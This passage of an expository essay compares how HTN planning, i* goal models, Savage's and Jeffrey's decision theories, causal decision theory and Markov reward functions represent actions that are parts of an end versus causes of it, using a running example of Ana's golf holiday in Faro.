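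Task insertion makes a formalism less expressive because the planner can always add more tasks. A method containing two rounds of golf guarantees at least two rounds, but it cannot limit the plan to exactly two. Without insertion, non-recursive task networks can specify any finite set of plans, including the set whose only member is "golf, golf".

STRIPS needs only conditional effects, which happen only if certain facts already hold, in order to count. For example, playing golf might make "one round" true if Ana has played none, and replace it with "two rounds" if she has played one. Höller and colleagues generalise this by giving each memory state of the recognising machine its own fact and using the actions' conditional effects to switch between facts as the machine switches between states. A record fact can then become a counter that goes up to any fixed number. Golf still causes this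 fact, however, so the repair makes the goal more demanding without making golf part of it.

### The price of a richer goal

For STRIPS problems without variables, a program can always determine whether a plan exists. If a plan passes through the same state twice, removing the steps in between leaves a plan that still reaches the goal, so the program has only finitely many plans to check. This doesn't work for task networks, because a compound task may require Ana to pass through the same state many times. If golf changes no facts, a week of seven rounds keeps returning to the same state, and removing the steps in between would remove rounds that the task requires.

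Erol and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. They took two context-free grammars and wrote one compound task for each, with methods that copy the grammar's rules. Preconditions force the two tasks to take turns, and each letter from the first task must be matched by the same letter from the second. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars can generate a common word, and no program can decide this for every pair of grammars. A planner that checks longer and longer plans will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does.

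Ana's holiday avoids this trouble because none of her tasks can lead back to itself. The problem is decidable when every task breaks down into strictly lower-level ones. It is also decidable if every network has a fixed order, which prevents interleaving, or if the planner may insert tasks.

Even checking a finished plan is harder with task networks than in STRIPS. Bercher, Höller and colleagues (2016) note in *More than a Name?* that checking a STRIPS plan takes time proportional to its length, while checking a plan against a task network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. One can check a STRIPS plan by following the states and looking at the last one. To check whether a week of activities was a way of carrying out "have a holiday", one has to find a set of replacements that would have produced it.

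Deciding whether a plan exists is much easier for task networks with no ordering constraints than for task networks in general. In *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated*, Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for these networks, as it is for STRIPS. Without ordering constraints, the methods restrict only how many times each action occurs. Lauer and colleagues therefore turned the methods into a grammar, the grammar into an arithmetic formula about these counts, and the formula into linear equations. They then added numerical counters to STRIPS to track the totals. Finally, they showed that if any plan exists, there is one whose length is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in the size of the problem. A program can search for such a plan while storing only the current state and counters.

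These unordered networks can still express requirements that STRIPS cannot. They can allow only the plan "golf, golf", or only plans with any number of rounds followed by the same number of dinners. For the second requirement, the modeller writes one method that replaces "holiday" with a round, a dinner and another "holiday", and a second that replaces "holiday" with nothing, so the numbers stay equal. Ordinary preconditions enforce the order, since golf can require a fact that dining out makes false. Planning takes more computation when the order of all tasks is fixed, as the best known methods for those problems take exponential time.

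Lauer and colleagues proved the same two results for STRIPS with linear constraints, where the modeller adds equations about how often each action occurs, such as "the number of rounds equals 2". This equation contains no compound task or methods, and it does not describe what a holiday consists of. So a formalism that can require two rounds of golf may still be unable to represent golf as part of a holiday. Linear constraints and task networks both allow goals to refer to actions as well as states. In the notation for outcome-based formalisms, *o*(*h*) then includes the actions in the history as well as its final state.

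### Parts and causes in one list

Replacing "play a round" with two nines looks like a clear case of dividing a whole into its parts. Replacing "get to Faro" with a booking and a flight is different, because the booking is finished months before the journey begins. Yet both methods have the same form. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* likewise describes flying to New York as making reservations, going to the airport, buying a ticket and boarding the plane, without separating the preparations from the journey.

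The formal definitions do not distinguish constitutive from causal means. Erol and colleagues interpret a compound task as the set of networks of actions that would carry it out, each with its constraints. Two tasks with the same set therefore have the same meaning in the model, even if the steps are parts of one and causes of the other. Bercher and colleagues say more bluntly that compound tasks are "just names" in standard HTN planning.

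Several researchers have tried to give the names of compound tasks more content by allowing the tasks to have their own preconditions and effects. In *More than a Name?*, for example, the task "move" changes an object's location, and a method replaces it with "pick" and "place". Bercher and colleagues compared proposed rules for deciding whether a method fits its task. The weakest requires each effect of the task to be an effect of at least one step in the method, and each precondition of the task to be a precondition of at least one step. A stricter rule, from Young, Pollack and Moore, also requires a chain of causal links between the task's preconditions and its effects.

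These rules check what a method's steps bring about, so they would catch a method for "move" that left the object where it was. If "play a round" has no effects in the model, the rules have nothing to check, and a method that replaced it with a trip to the supermarket would pass the weakest one. If the modeller adds the effect "Ana has played golf", the rule requires some step to produce this fact, and the scorecard is again an acceptable substitute. The added content is causal, so it cannot distinguish a part of golf from something that leaves the same record.

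The explanations that planners generate for their plans are more promising. Bercher and colleagues describe a system, by Seegebarth and others, that gives two kinds of reason for an action. Either the action supplies a fact that another action needs, or it came from the decomposition of a compound task. If Ana is playing the back nine, the system can explain this as part of playing a round, which is part of having a holiday. This is close to the answer "I'm on holiday", and a STRIPS planner can't produce a comparable explanation.

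But the two reasons do not correspond to causes and parts. The system can give both reasons for booking the flight, because booking supplies the ticket that flying needs and also comes from the decomposition of "get to Faro". The front nine is as much a part of the round as the back nine, but it may have both reasons too, since it leaves Ana at the tenth tee, where the back nine has to start.

Task insertion would let a modeller separate constitutive from causal means by convention. She could put only the parts of a goal in its methods and let the planner insert whatever else is needed. "Have a holiday" would list golf and dinner, and the planner would add the booking and the flight because Ana cannot play in Faro without being there. Renting clubs would no longer need its own method. Höller and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the methods give the basic structure of a solution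 and the planner fills in the rest. But nothing enforces the convention, so a modeller could still put a booking in a method alongside a round of golf. The planner may also insert actions that serve no purpose.

### Two links in goal models, and then one

Software engineers have faced the same question while drawing diagrams of what people want from a system. In the first half of the 1990s, Eric Yu proposed i*, pronounced "i star", a language for modelling the goals of the people and organisations involved and the ways in which they depend on one another. Ayala, Cares and colleagues, in *A Comparative Analysis of i\*-Based Agent-Oriented Modeling Languages*, describe two separate links in Yu's version:

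- A means-end link connects an end with something that contributes to achieving it. The means is usually a task, and several means to one end are alternatives.
- A task-decomposition link connects a task with its components, which may be other tasks, goals or resources. If there are several components, the task needs all of them.

In such a diagram, "fly" and "take the train" would be means to the goal "be in Faro", while the front nine and the back nine would be components of the task "play a round". This distinction comes closer to separating causes from parts than anything in standard HTN planning.

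The match is not exact, because the two links also distinguish "any of these" from "all of these". Golf and tennis might be alternative ways for Ana to spend an active afternoon, so a modeller would naturally use means-end links, although playing either game would constitute the active afternoon rather than cause it. Conversely, a ticket could appear as a component of the task "fly to Faro" because the task requires one. Ayala and colleagues also found that two later variants of i* differ from Yu's version, and from each other, in which elements the links may connect.

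These disagreements led some researchers to ask what the links mean. Two papers on the subject appeared in *iStar 2011*, the workshop proceedings edited by Castro, Franch and colleagues (2011). In "Ontological Analysis of Means-End Links", Franch, Guizzardi, Guizzardi and López used UFO, a general theory of the basic categories that a model can describe. Earlier attempts to reconcile the dialects had mostly compared their syntax. Franch and his co-authors wanted to define the core constructs so that the community could agree on a standard meaning, and they began with the means-end link. Guizzardi, Franch and colleagues (2013) continued the project in *Ontological Distinctions between Means-End and Contribution Links in the i\* Framework*, aiming to make the language more uniform and easier for newcomers to learn.

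"The Mysteries of Goal Decomposition", by Munro, Liaskos and Aranda, reports a pilot study with senior information technology students who had no working knowledge of goal modelling. The students watched a short video about breaking goals down, read a description of a meeting-scheduling problem, and had about 40 minutes to draw a model. They all had the same instructions and text, but their models ranged from 18 to 58 nodes and from 7 to 22 decompositions.

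Two of the more similar models show what the students disagreed about. Both included contacting participants by phone and email. One student added paper, while the other added asking in person and checking the participant's agenda, which the first student had treated as separate from talking to participants. One student's top goal was to gather information about when people were available, and the other's was to find available dates. Munro and colleagues point out that the steps under "find available dates" might not achieve it, since everyone could reply and still have no free date in common. Gathering availability, by contrast, consists only of collecting the replies. Both students used much the same steps and the same type of diagram, but one had broken an activity into its parts and the other had listed causes of a result.

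The pilot was small in scope and its participants were beginners, so it provides little evidence about how experienced modellers work. Munro and colleagues also found several experiments in other fields in which people made better judgements or had more ideas when someone else had broken the problem down for them. For example, students estimated how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970 more accurately if they first answered questions about the population, family size and camera ownership. These experiments did not examine how people come up with a decomposition, or what happens when they are given a bad one. Munro and colleagues also left open whether an "or" decomposition is really a decomposition or just a list of alternative "and" decompositions.

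The i* community eventually settled on a common version, iStar 2.0, to unify and simplify the language. It replaced the means-end and decomposition links with a single refinement link. This link can still show whether Ana needs all of the items below a goal or only one of them, but it doesn't distinguish means from components. Critics reply that the confusion remains, because the new link connects different pairs of elements and means something different for each pair. Readers have to work out from the words in the boxes whether a refinement is causal or constitutive.

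### Performing and achieving

Erol and colleagues' language draws one relevant distinction, between compound tasks, written perform[*t*], and goal tasks, written achieve[*l*]. Every method for a goal task carries an implicit condition that *l* is true at the end, and every goal task has a built-in method of doing nothing when *l* is already true. Compound tasks have neither, so an agent can carry them out only by the methods that the modeller has written, and the final state may be irrelevant.

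If Ana played golf last week and the model still contains the fact "Ana has played golf", then achieve[Ana has played golf] requires nothing further from her, but perform[play a round] requires her to play another round. Similarly, someone who owns a house has already achieved the goal of having one, but still has to do all the work if the task is to build one.

A modeller can use the two forms to distinguish between the steps listed for flying. She can replace "book flight" with achieve[has ticket], which a ticket from a friend would also satisfy, and keep "fly to Faro" as an action. If she also keeps golf as a compound task, the steps that Ana would gladly skip are goals and the ones Ana wants to do are activities.

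This works for Ana's flight and her golf, but not in every case. Her piano teacher might insist on an hour of practice each evening to improve Saturday's performance. The practice is something to perform, but the teacher values it only as a cause. Being away from home is a state to achieve, but for many people it is part of what a holiday is.

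## Utility functions over outcomes

Plans and tasks either succeed or fail, but Ana's wishes come in degrees, and she has to plan without knowing whether it will rain. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, handles both by comparing the average utilities of her options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the theory seems to prescribe having consistent preferences and preferring the means that one expects, on average, to lead to one's ends. Whether those means can include a part of the end depends on what a modeller may count as an outcome.

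### Acts, states and outcomes

Leonard Savage set out the best-known version of the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state, in Savage's sense, is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control, such as the weather. An outcome is something good or bad that happens to the agent. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If *f*(*s*) is the outcome of act *f* in state *s*, the expected utility of the act is

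*U*(*f*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *P* gives the agent's probabilities for the states and *u* her utilities for the outcomes. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy six axioms chooses as if she were maximising this sum for some *P* and *u*.

The utilities measure strength of preference. If Ana's best outcome has a utility of 10 and her worst has a utility of 0, she would exchange an outcome with a utility of 4 for a lottery with a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst.

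Suppose Ana arrives in Faro exhausted, and can recover by going out to play golf or by taking a pill. Golf will leave her rested unless the course is flooded, and the pill will do so unless it comes from a bad batch. She thinks the course has a 0.9 chance of being dry and the pill has a 0.9 chance of being good, and that these are independent.

| | Dry, good pill (0.81) | Dry, bad pill (0.09) | Flooded, good pill (0.09) | Flooded, bad pill (0.01) |
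|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go out to play golf | rested | rested | tired | tired |
| Take the pill | rested | tired | rested | tired |

With a utility of 10 for "rested" and 0 for "tired", both acts have an expected utility of 9. Other numbers wouldn't separate them either. To see why, group the states in Savage's sum by the outcome they lead to:

*U*(*f*) = Σₒ *u*(*o*) · *P*(*f* yields *o*).

The act now affects the sum only through the probability it gives to each outcome. Two acts with the same probability distribution over outcomes must have the same expected utility, whatever *u* is. Savage's theory therefore requires Ana to be indifferent between the golf and the pill, but she isn't.

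Allowing for different attitudes to risk would not break the tie between the golf and the pill. Lara Buchak's theory (2013), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an alternative to Savage's, adds a function for how willing someone is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad, but this function also works on the probabilities of outcomes.

### Writing the act into the outcome

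Many decision theorists would say the table describes outcomes too coarsely. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, each consequence in a well-formed decision problem must settle every matter the agent intrinsically cares about. Ana cares about how she gets her rest, so "rested" is not specific enough. The standard repair is to split it into "rested by golf", with a utility of 10, and "rested by pill", with a utility of 4. Golf now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the pill has 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Ana should choose golf as long as the chance of a dry course is above 36%.

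An outcome in Savage's theory can be a whole course of events, such as an afternoon that includes a round of golf, whereas a goal state comes at the end of one. A utility function can therefore assign value to the activity itself as well as to what it leaves behind.

However, another condition in Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* is that acts have no value "except as a means for producing consequences". The golf therefore appears twice, as an act with no value of its own and as part of a valuable consequence that the act produces. Taken literally, this means that Ana's golf produces an afternoon that includes the golf. The equation *f*(*s*) = *o* doesn't require this reading, since it could equally mean that doing *f* in *s* amounts to *o*. But Savage's notation doesn't distinguish leading to an outcome from being part of it. In the outcome "rested by golf", for example, the golf both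 causes the rest and is part of the afternoon.

The difference isn't visible in the numbers either. Golf may get six extra points because it is part of a good holiday, or because it has an effect that the modeller left out, such as the friends Ana makes at the clubhouse. In the second case, a more careful modeller would attach the six points to "has made friends", and a choir where Ana made as many friends would be just as good.

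Sen (1997) generalised this kind of repair in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is what people end up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how they got it. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. Her behaviour looks inconsistent if the outcomes are just who sits where, but if they include the process, getting the chair by grabbing it is a different and worse outcome than being led to it, so she can still be maximising. The process can also include who does the choosing, so Ana might assign a higher utility to a round she chose than to an identical round her employer arranged.

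"Rested" is a culmination outcome, and "rested by golf" is a more comprehensive one. But Sen distinguishes a result from the way someone reaches it, and the booking and the flight are part of how Ana becomes rested, just as the golf is. A fully comprehensive outcome therefore includes all three.

A modeller who may split outcomes needs a limit on how finely to split them. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In one of his examples, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are cyclic unless staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different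 outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. On Broome's principle, Maurice may treat these outcomes as different if it is rational to care about the cowardice.

By the same principle, Ana may distinguish rest from playing golf from rest from taking a pill, but not rest after booking on a Monday from rest after booking on a Tuesday. This excludes trivial differences but not causal means. For example, if Ana has promised a friend not to fly, she can rationally prefer the train to the plane, even though the train is only her way of getting to Faro. The principle also depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which Savage's axioms don't provide.

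### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's axioms apply to preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including functions that no available action could produce. Broome named this the rectangular field assumption. It causes little trouble while the outcomes are "rested" and "tired", since an act that leaves Ana rested on a flooded day could be a nap. After the repair, she also has to rank an impossible act, which leaves her rested by golf on a day when the course is flooded.

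Three outcomes and four states give 3⁴ = 81 acts. If a flooded course rules out "rested by golf" and a bad pill rules out "rested by pill", the four states in the table have 3, 2, 2 and 1 possible outcomes. Only 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 acts avoid an impossible combination, but Ana must also rank the other 69.

Savage needed the extra acts to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. To find out which of two events Ana thinks more likely, he would see whether she prefers a bet that pays a good prize if the first event happens or a bet that pays the same prize if the second does. If the prize is "rested by golf" and one of the events is a flooded course, nobody could offer her the bet on the flood.

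The axioms also lead the modeller to describe outcomes in detail, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One axiom requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the modeller has to specify the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". The rectangular field assumption then requires an act that provides "lemonade in hot weather" even when the weather is cold. A more accurate description of what someone cares about therefore adds nonsensical acts that the agent has to rank.

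One response is to let the utility of an outcome vary with the state, so that "lemonade" can be worth more in the heat. This doesn't help in Ana's case, because on a dry day with a good pill, golf and the pill both leave her "rested" in the same state and so still get the same utility.

Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* defends the large set of acts as an idealisation. Real people can't bring most of these prospects about, but imagining attitudes to them often helps one decide among realistic acts. This defence is plausible for an act like "receive €100 whatever happens", but much less so for golf on a flooded course, because it isn't clear what Ana is supposed to imagine.

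A better reply is that the theory can do without most of these acts. A note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Richard Bradley (2007) reached a result like Savage's without the assumption, by adding structure to the set of prospects. Savage also assumed that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. One such act is "rested by golf, come what may". *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu 2018) shows that two constant acts of unequal value are enough, provided that the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The two could be "receive €100 whatever happens" and "receive nothing whatever happens", neither of which involves golf. Much of the trouble therefore comes from the way Savage built the theory, and a modeller can avoid it while keeping golf in the outcome.

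### A utility function for any behaviour

The repair's other drawback is that it may work too well. Decision theorists have long applied the repair to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the puzzle, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and chooses between two options in each of two situations.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
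| First choice, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose the safe option in the first situation and the gamble in the second. No utility function on money fits both choices. Within each situation, tickets 35–100 pay the same under either option, so they cancel out. The first choice then requires

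0.34 *u*($2,400) > 0.33 *u*($2,500) + 0.01 *u*($0),

and the second requires the opposite. But a utility function does fit if winning nothing after refusing a certain $2,400 is a separate outcome, "nothing, with regret". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theorist could redescribe the outcomes in this way whenever someone violates the theory. The theory would then never find anyone irrational.

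Some moral philosophers have used the same freedom deliberately, in a programme called consequentializing. A moral rule against lying seems to be about acts rather than outcomes, but a modeller can include "Ana has lied" in every outcome of lying and rank those outcomes low. However freely she describes the outcomes, she can still get implausible results when she applies an absolute prohibition to risky acts. Suppose that no benefit can outweigh killing an innocent person, so that any outcome with such a killing ranks below every outcome without one. An act with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person, such as driving to the golf course, would then rank below every act with no such chance.

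Rohin Shah made a similar point about artificial agents in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to coherence arguments, if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and sometimes does better. Many people concluded that highly intelligent AI systems would maximise expected utility and would therefore be dangerous. Shah replied that every agent maximises some utility function. For any policy, let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and an agent who departs from it gets less.

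Suppose Ana spends each of seven mornings in Faro walking to the airport and back. This function assigns her week a value of 7, and assigns at most 6 to a week in which she plays golf on any of those mornings. Her walks therefore maximise utility. Shah adds that if the agent's world involves no uncertainty, the axioms of the theory require only that her preferences be transitive, meaning that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she also prefers *A* to *C*.

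Shah's function also affects the distinction between parts and causes. If Ana's policy is to book a flight, fly out and play golf, each action earns 1 because it is what the policy prescribes, and none earns anything for what it leads to. When the only outcomes were "rested" and "tired", golf could count only as a cause. Here the booking counts only as a part. A modeller who widens the outcomes to make room for golf therefore needs a reason to stop before she has included everything Ana does. (The next section discusses utilities that add up rewards along a history.)

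Shah's critics mostly accept the construction but dispute its importance. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound, but says the more important question is when it is a good idea to model a system as a maximiser. According to *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, expected utility theory seems to predict nothing, or at best to make weak predictions when combined with some notion of complexity.

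Complexity does separate Ana's utility function from Shah's. Nobody can write down Shah's function without already knowing what the agent would do in every situation, so it is as complicated as the behaviour it is meant to explain. Ana's function, "rested by golf 10, rested by pill 4, tired 0", fits on one line and rules out some choices. For example, golf with a 50% chance of a dry course has an expected utility of 5, so the function is wrong if Ana instead takes a pill that is certain to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar constraint, that the best account of someone's preferences balances fit and simplicity. Another reply in the same entry is to stop treating the theory as a test of rationality and use it to organise descriptions of what people want and believe.

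The objection is therefore strongest against someone who infers that an agent has goals just because some utility function fits its behaviour. It is much weaker against a modeller who fixes a short list of outcomes before observing Ana's behaviour.

### Acts and outcomes of one kind

In Savage's theory, golf had to be both an act and an ingredient of an outcome. Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965) avoids the duplication by having only one kind of thing. Whatever an agent can believe or want is a proposition, which one can think of as the set of possible worlds where it is true. Acts are the propositions that the agent has the power to make true. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the different ways in which *p* could be true, the desirability of *p* is

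*Des*(*p*) = Σᵢ *Des*(*pᵢ*) · *P*(*pᵢ* | *p*).

The desirability of an act is the average desirability of the worlds it leaves open, weighted by their probability given the act. If Ana goes out to play golf, she will end up rested by golf with probability 0.9 or tired with probability 0.1, so the act's desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. For the pill it is 3.6, as before. But the modeller no longer has to define a separate outcome that includes golf, because the worlds in which Ana plays golf already include it.

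Jeffrey's agents also have fewer strange things to rank. They rank only propositions that they give a probability above zero, so they don't have to rank "Ana is rested by golf on a flooded course". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this in favour of Jeffrey's approach, since Savage's requires agents to rank clearly impossible acts. However, the preferences of Jeffrey's agents may not determine their probabilities. Two probability functions can sometimes fit the same preferences equally well even when they differ on which of two events is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

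Jeffrey's formula clearly has room for constitutive means. To see whether it distinguishes them from causes, suppose that Ana gives a desirability of 8 to playing a round and having a golfing day, and also to taking a sleeping pill and sleeping well. Taking the pill and sleeping badly has a desirability of 2. Playing a round makes the day a golfing day by definition. The sleeping pill is a drug, and Ana believes that it never fails. Then

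*Des*(round) = 8 × 1 = 8,

*Des*(pill) = 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8.

One probability is 1 because of what "golfing day" means and the other because of how the drug works. The formula treats them the same because it uses only Ana's present probabilities. If she heard about a bad batch and lowered the pill's chance of working to 0.9, the pill's desirability would fall to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, but no news could make her doubt that a day with a round of golf in it is a golfing day.

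Possible worlds might capture the difference between constitutive and causal means. Ana has a golfing day in every world where she plays a round, but in some worlds she takes the pill and still sleeps badly, even if she gives those worlds a probability of zero. A modeller could keep those worlds in the model, although they don't affect Ana's ranking, and then check whether the end occurs in every world where the act does.

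However, this check would miss many parts. Food poisoning could still spoil Ana's holiday after her golf, so the probability of a good holiday given golf might be 0.7. The probability given a flight could easily be the same. Jeffrey's theory therefore admits constitutive means more naturally than Savage's does, but it doesn't distinguish them from causal means.

### Causal decision theory

Jeffrey's formula also gives weight to an act's being a sign of a good outcome, even if the act doesn't cause it. Suppose Ana tends to play golf on days without a crisis at her office. She thinks that the chance of a quiet day at the office is 0.9 if she plays and 0.5 if she doesn't, although her playing has no effect on the office. If a quiet day is worth 10, it contributes 9 to the desirability of playing and 5 to that of not playing. The formula therefore favours golf partly because playing is a sign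 of a quiet day.

Causal decision theory removes this advantage. In the version due to Robert Stalnaker, and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the value of an act *A* is

*U*(*A*) = Σₒ *P*(*A* □→ *O*) · *V*(*O*),

where *A* □→ *O* means that if the agent did *A*, *O* would be the outcome, and *V* is the value of that outcome. If Ana is equally likely to play or not, her overall probability of a quiet day is 0.7. Since the office would be quiet or not whatever she did, a quiet day contributes 7 to both options.

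The formula above gives Ana the full 8 points for a golfing day, because today would be a golfing day if she played a round. The name "causal decision theory" suggests that only effects should count, and a theory that took this literally would leave out the golfing day, which isn't an effect of playing a round. Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, includes constitution among the cases where causation and counterfactual dependence differ, since an action can constitute a good outcome instead of causing it. Hedden concludes that we should prefer counterfactual decision theory to "causal decision theory, properly so called".

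Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that Hedden has misidentified the opponent. Gallow reviews the work of causal decision theory's founders and argues that they all relied on counterfactuals, including Brian Skyrms, who preferred to avoid them but accepted a counterfactual version of the theory. On this account, Hedden's theory is the most popular version of causal decision theory, not a rival to it. Gallow and Hedden therefore disagree largely about what causal decision theory has always been. The golf counts under the formula that Hedden defends and Gallow attributes to the founders.

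David Lewis's version comes closer to separating an act from its effects. Lewis values an act by

*U*(*A*) = Σ_K *P*(*K*) · *V*(*AK*),

where each *K* is a hypothesis about how things depend on what the agent does. The value *V*(*AK*) belongs to the act and the hypothesis together, so any value that Ana finds in playing golf is already included. As Gallow explains, Lewis also assumed that one can describe everything else that matters to the agent by means of occurrences "mereologically distinct from your choice", meaning that they share no part with it. The golf would then be on one side of the line, and Ana's tan and good mood on the other.

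But Lewis distinguishes what an agent does from everything else. Ana both books the flight and plays golf, so his distinction doesn't separate the two. *V* also gives a single number to the act and its surroundings together, which doesn't show how much each contributes. Causal decision theory therefore excludes mere signs, which Jeffrey's theory allows, but it still treats parts and causes alike.

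### Ranking options by their properties

All the theories so far compress Ana's reasons into numbers. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, start from the reasons. Each option has various properties, and only some of them are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what the agent chooses. The agent ranks sets of properties and chooses the option whose set of salient properties ranks highest. If "restful" and "includes golf" are salient for Ana, she might rank the sets like this:

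{restful, includes golf} > {restful} > {}.

Golf then ranks above the pill, even if both are certain to leave her rested. It ranks higher because of a property it has, so the modeller doesn't need to add an outcome that golf produces. That property also explains why Ana chose golf, which a utility of 10 doesn't.

Properties can belong to the option, to the situation, or to the two together. "Includes walking" is a property of golf in any situation, and "Ana is on holiday" is a property of her situation. "Is part of Ana's holiday" depends on both, because a round in Faro in July has this property and a round near her office in November doesn't. Dietrich and List's examples include whether an option conforms to a social norm that applies in the situation. Sen's party guest could be avoiding a property of this kind, since whether she is grabbing the best chair depends on which other chairs are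 free.

This is a good way to represent actions that count as something else. Raising a hand has the property of being a vote when done in a club meeting, but not in a taxi queue. The modeller can include this property without adding the effect that the planning notation needed.

However, "causes rest" is also a property, and the framework does not distinguish properties about parts from other properties. A modeller can list "is part of the holiday", but the framework has no rules for what follows from it, such as that a part of the golf is also part of the holiday.

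Properties do help with the worry that any behaviour fits some utility function. Paris School of Economics' *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* criticises classical choice theory for "postdicting", because a preference relation built from observed choices only recovers those choices. Properties can recur in new combinations, so a modeller can use them to predict new choices. If Ana chose golf in Faro because she wanted an activity that was restful and included golf, a modeller can predict how she would choose in Scotland between a wet round of golf and a dry museum. The framework also lets a theorist state openly which properties may count as reasons, the kind of restriction Broome wanted for outcomes.

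The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that choices don't settle which properties an agent is responding to. Suppose someone chooses coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model on which the person responds only to the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. An experimenter could test the two explanations by swapping the cups, but it is harder to separate part of an outcome from its most reliable effects. Every round of golf that Ana plays leaves her with a memory of it, so "includes golf" and "leaves a memory of golf" fit her choices equally well. Golf would be part of what she wants if she is responding to the first property, and a cause of what she wants if she is responding to the second. An experimenter could separate them by offering her a pill that gave her the memory without the round, but no such pill exists,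 so for now it would be easier to ask her.

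## Reward functions

A utility function over outcomes can assign value to Ana's golf only by assigning value to a whole outcome that includes it, while a reward function assigns value one step at a time. Reward functions are the standard way to specify goals in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Developers also use them to train language models. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If this "reward hypothesis" is right, a reward function should be able to represent an action that is part of an end as well as one that leads to it.

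### What a step pays and what it leads to

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current step. It can take any of three forms, all of which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow:

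- A reward on states, *R*(*s*), pays for being in a state. Ana might earn 1 for each day she is in Faro.
- A reward on state-action pairs, *r*(*s*, *a*), pays for doing something in a state. Ana might earn 10 for a round of golf in Faro and nothing for a round near her office.
- A reward on transitions, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), also depends on the next state. A dinner might pay 5 if it leaves Ana well and −5 if it leaves her ill.

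If playing golf changes no fact in the model, a reward on states has the same problem as a goal state, because Ana gets no more reward for a morning of golf than for an idle one. A reward on state-action pairs avoids this without adding a fact to record that she played, because she gets the reward of 10 for playing itself.

An agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less, so the return is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the return the agent can expect from there. The value of taking action *a* in that state is

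*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. For rewards on transitions, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) goes inside the average.

Suppose Ana receives a reward of −1 for booking a flight and another −1 for flying. The flight leaves with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, she stays at home and receives no further reward. In Faro she plays a round for a reward of 10, and the episode ends. With γ = 1, the values are as follows.

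| Action | Reward for the step | Expected value of the next state | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book flight | −1 | 8 | 7 |
| Fly to Faro | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Play golf | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This looks like a clean division between constitutive and causal means. An action's value as part of the holiday is in *r*, and its value as a cause is in *V*. Neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's had separate numbers for the two. An action that is both a part and a cause, like Ana's piano practice, can have both kinds of value. Setting γ to 0 removes the causal value, so Ana would still play golf if she were already on the course, but she would never book a flight to get there.

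However, the equation separates value by when it occurs. Whatever happens within a step counts towards *r*, including the step's immediate effects. For example, a reward function on transitions could give Ana 2 whenever golf turns "tired" into "rested", although the rest is an effect of the golf. If each step lasted a week, even the benefits of the flight would count towards *r*. Conversely, when Ana is on the first tee, the back nine counts towards *V* because it comes later, even though it is as much a part of her round as the first hole.

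### Products and activities

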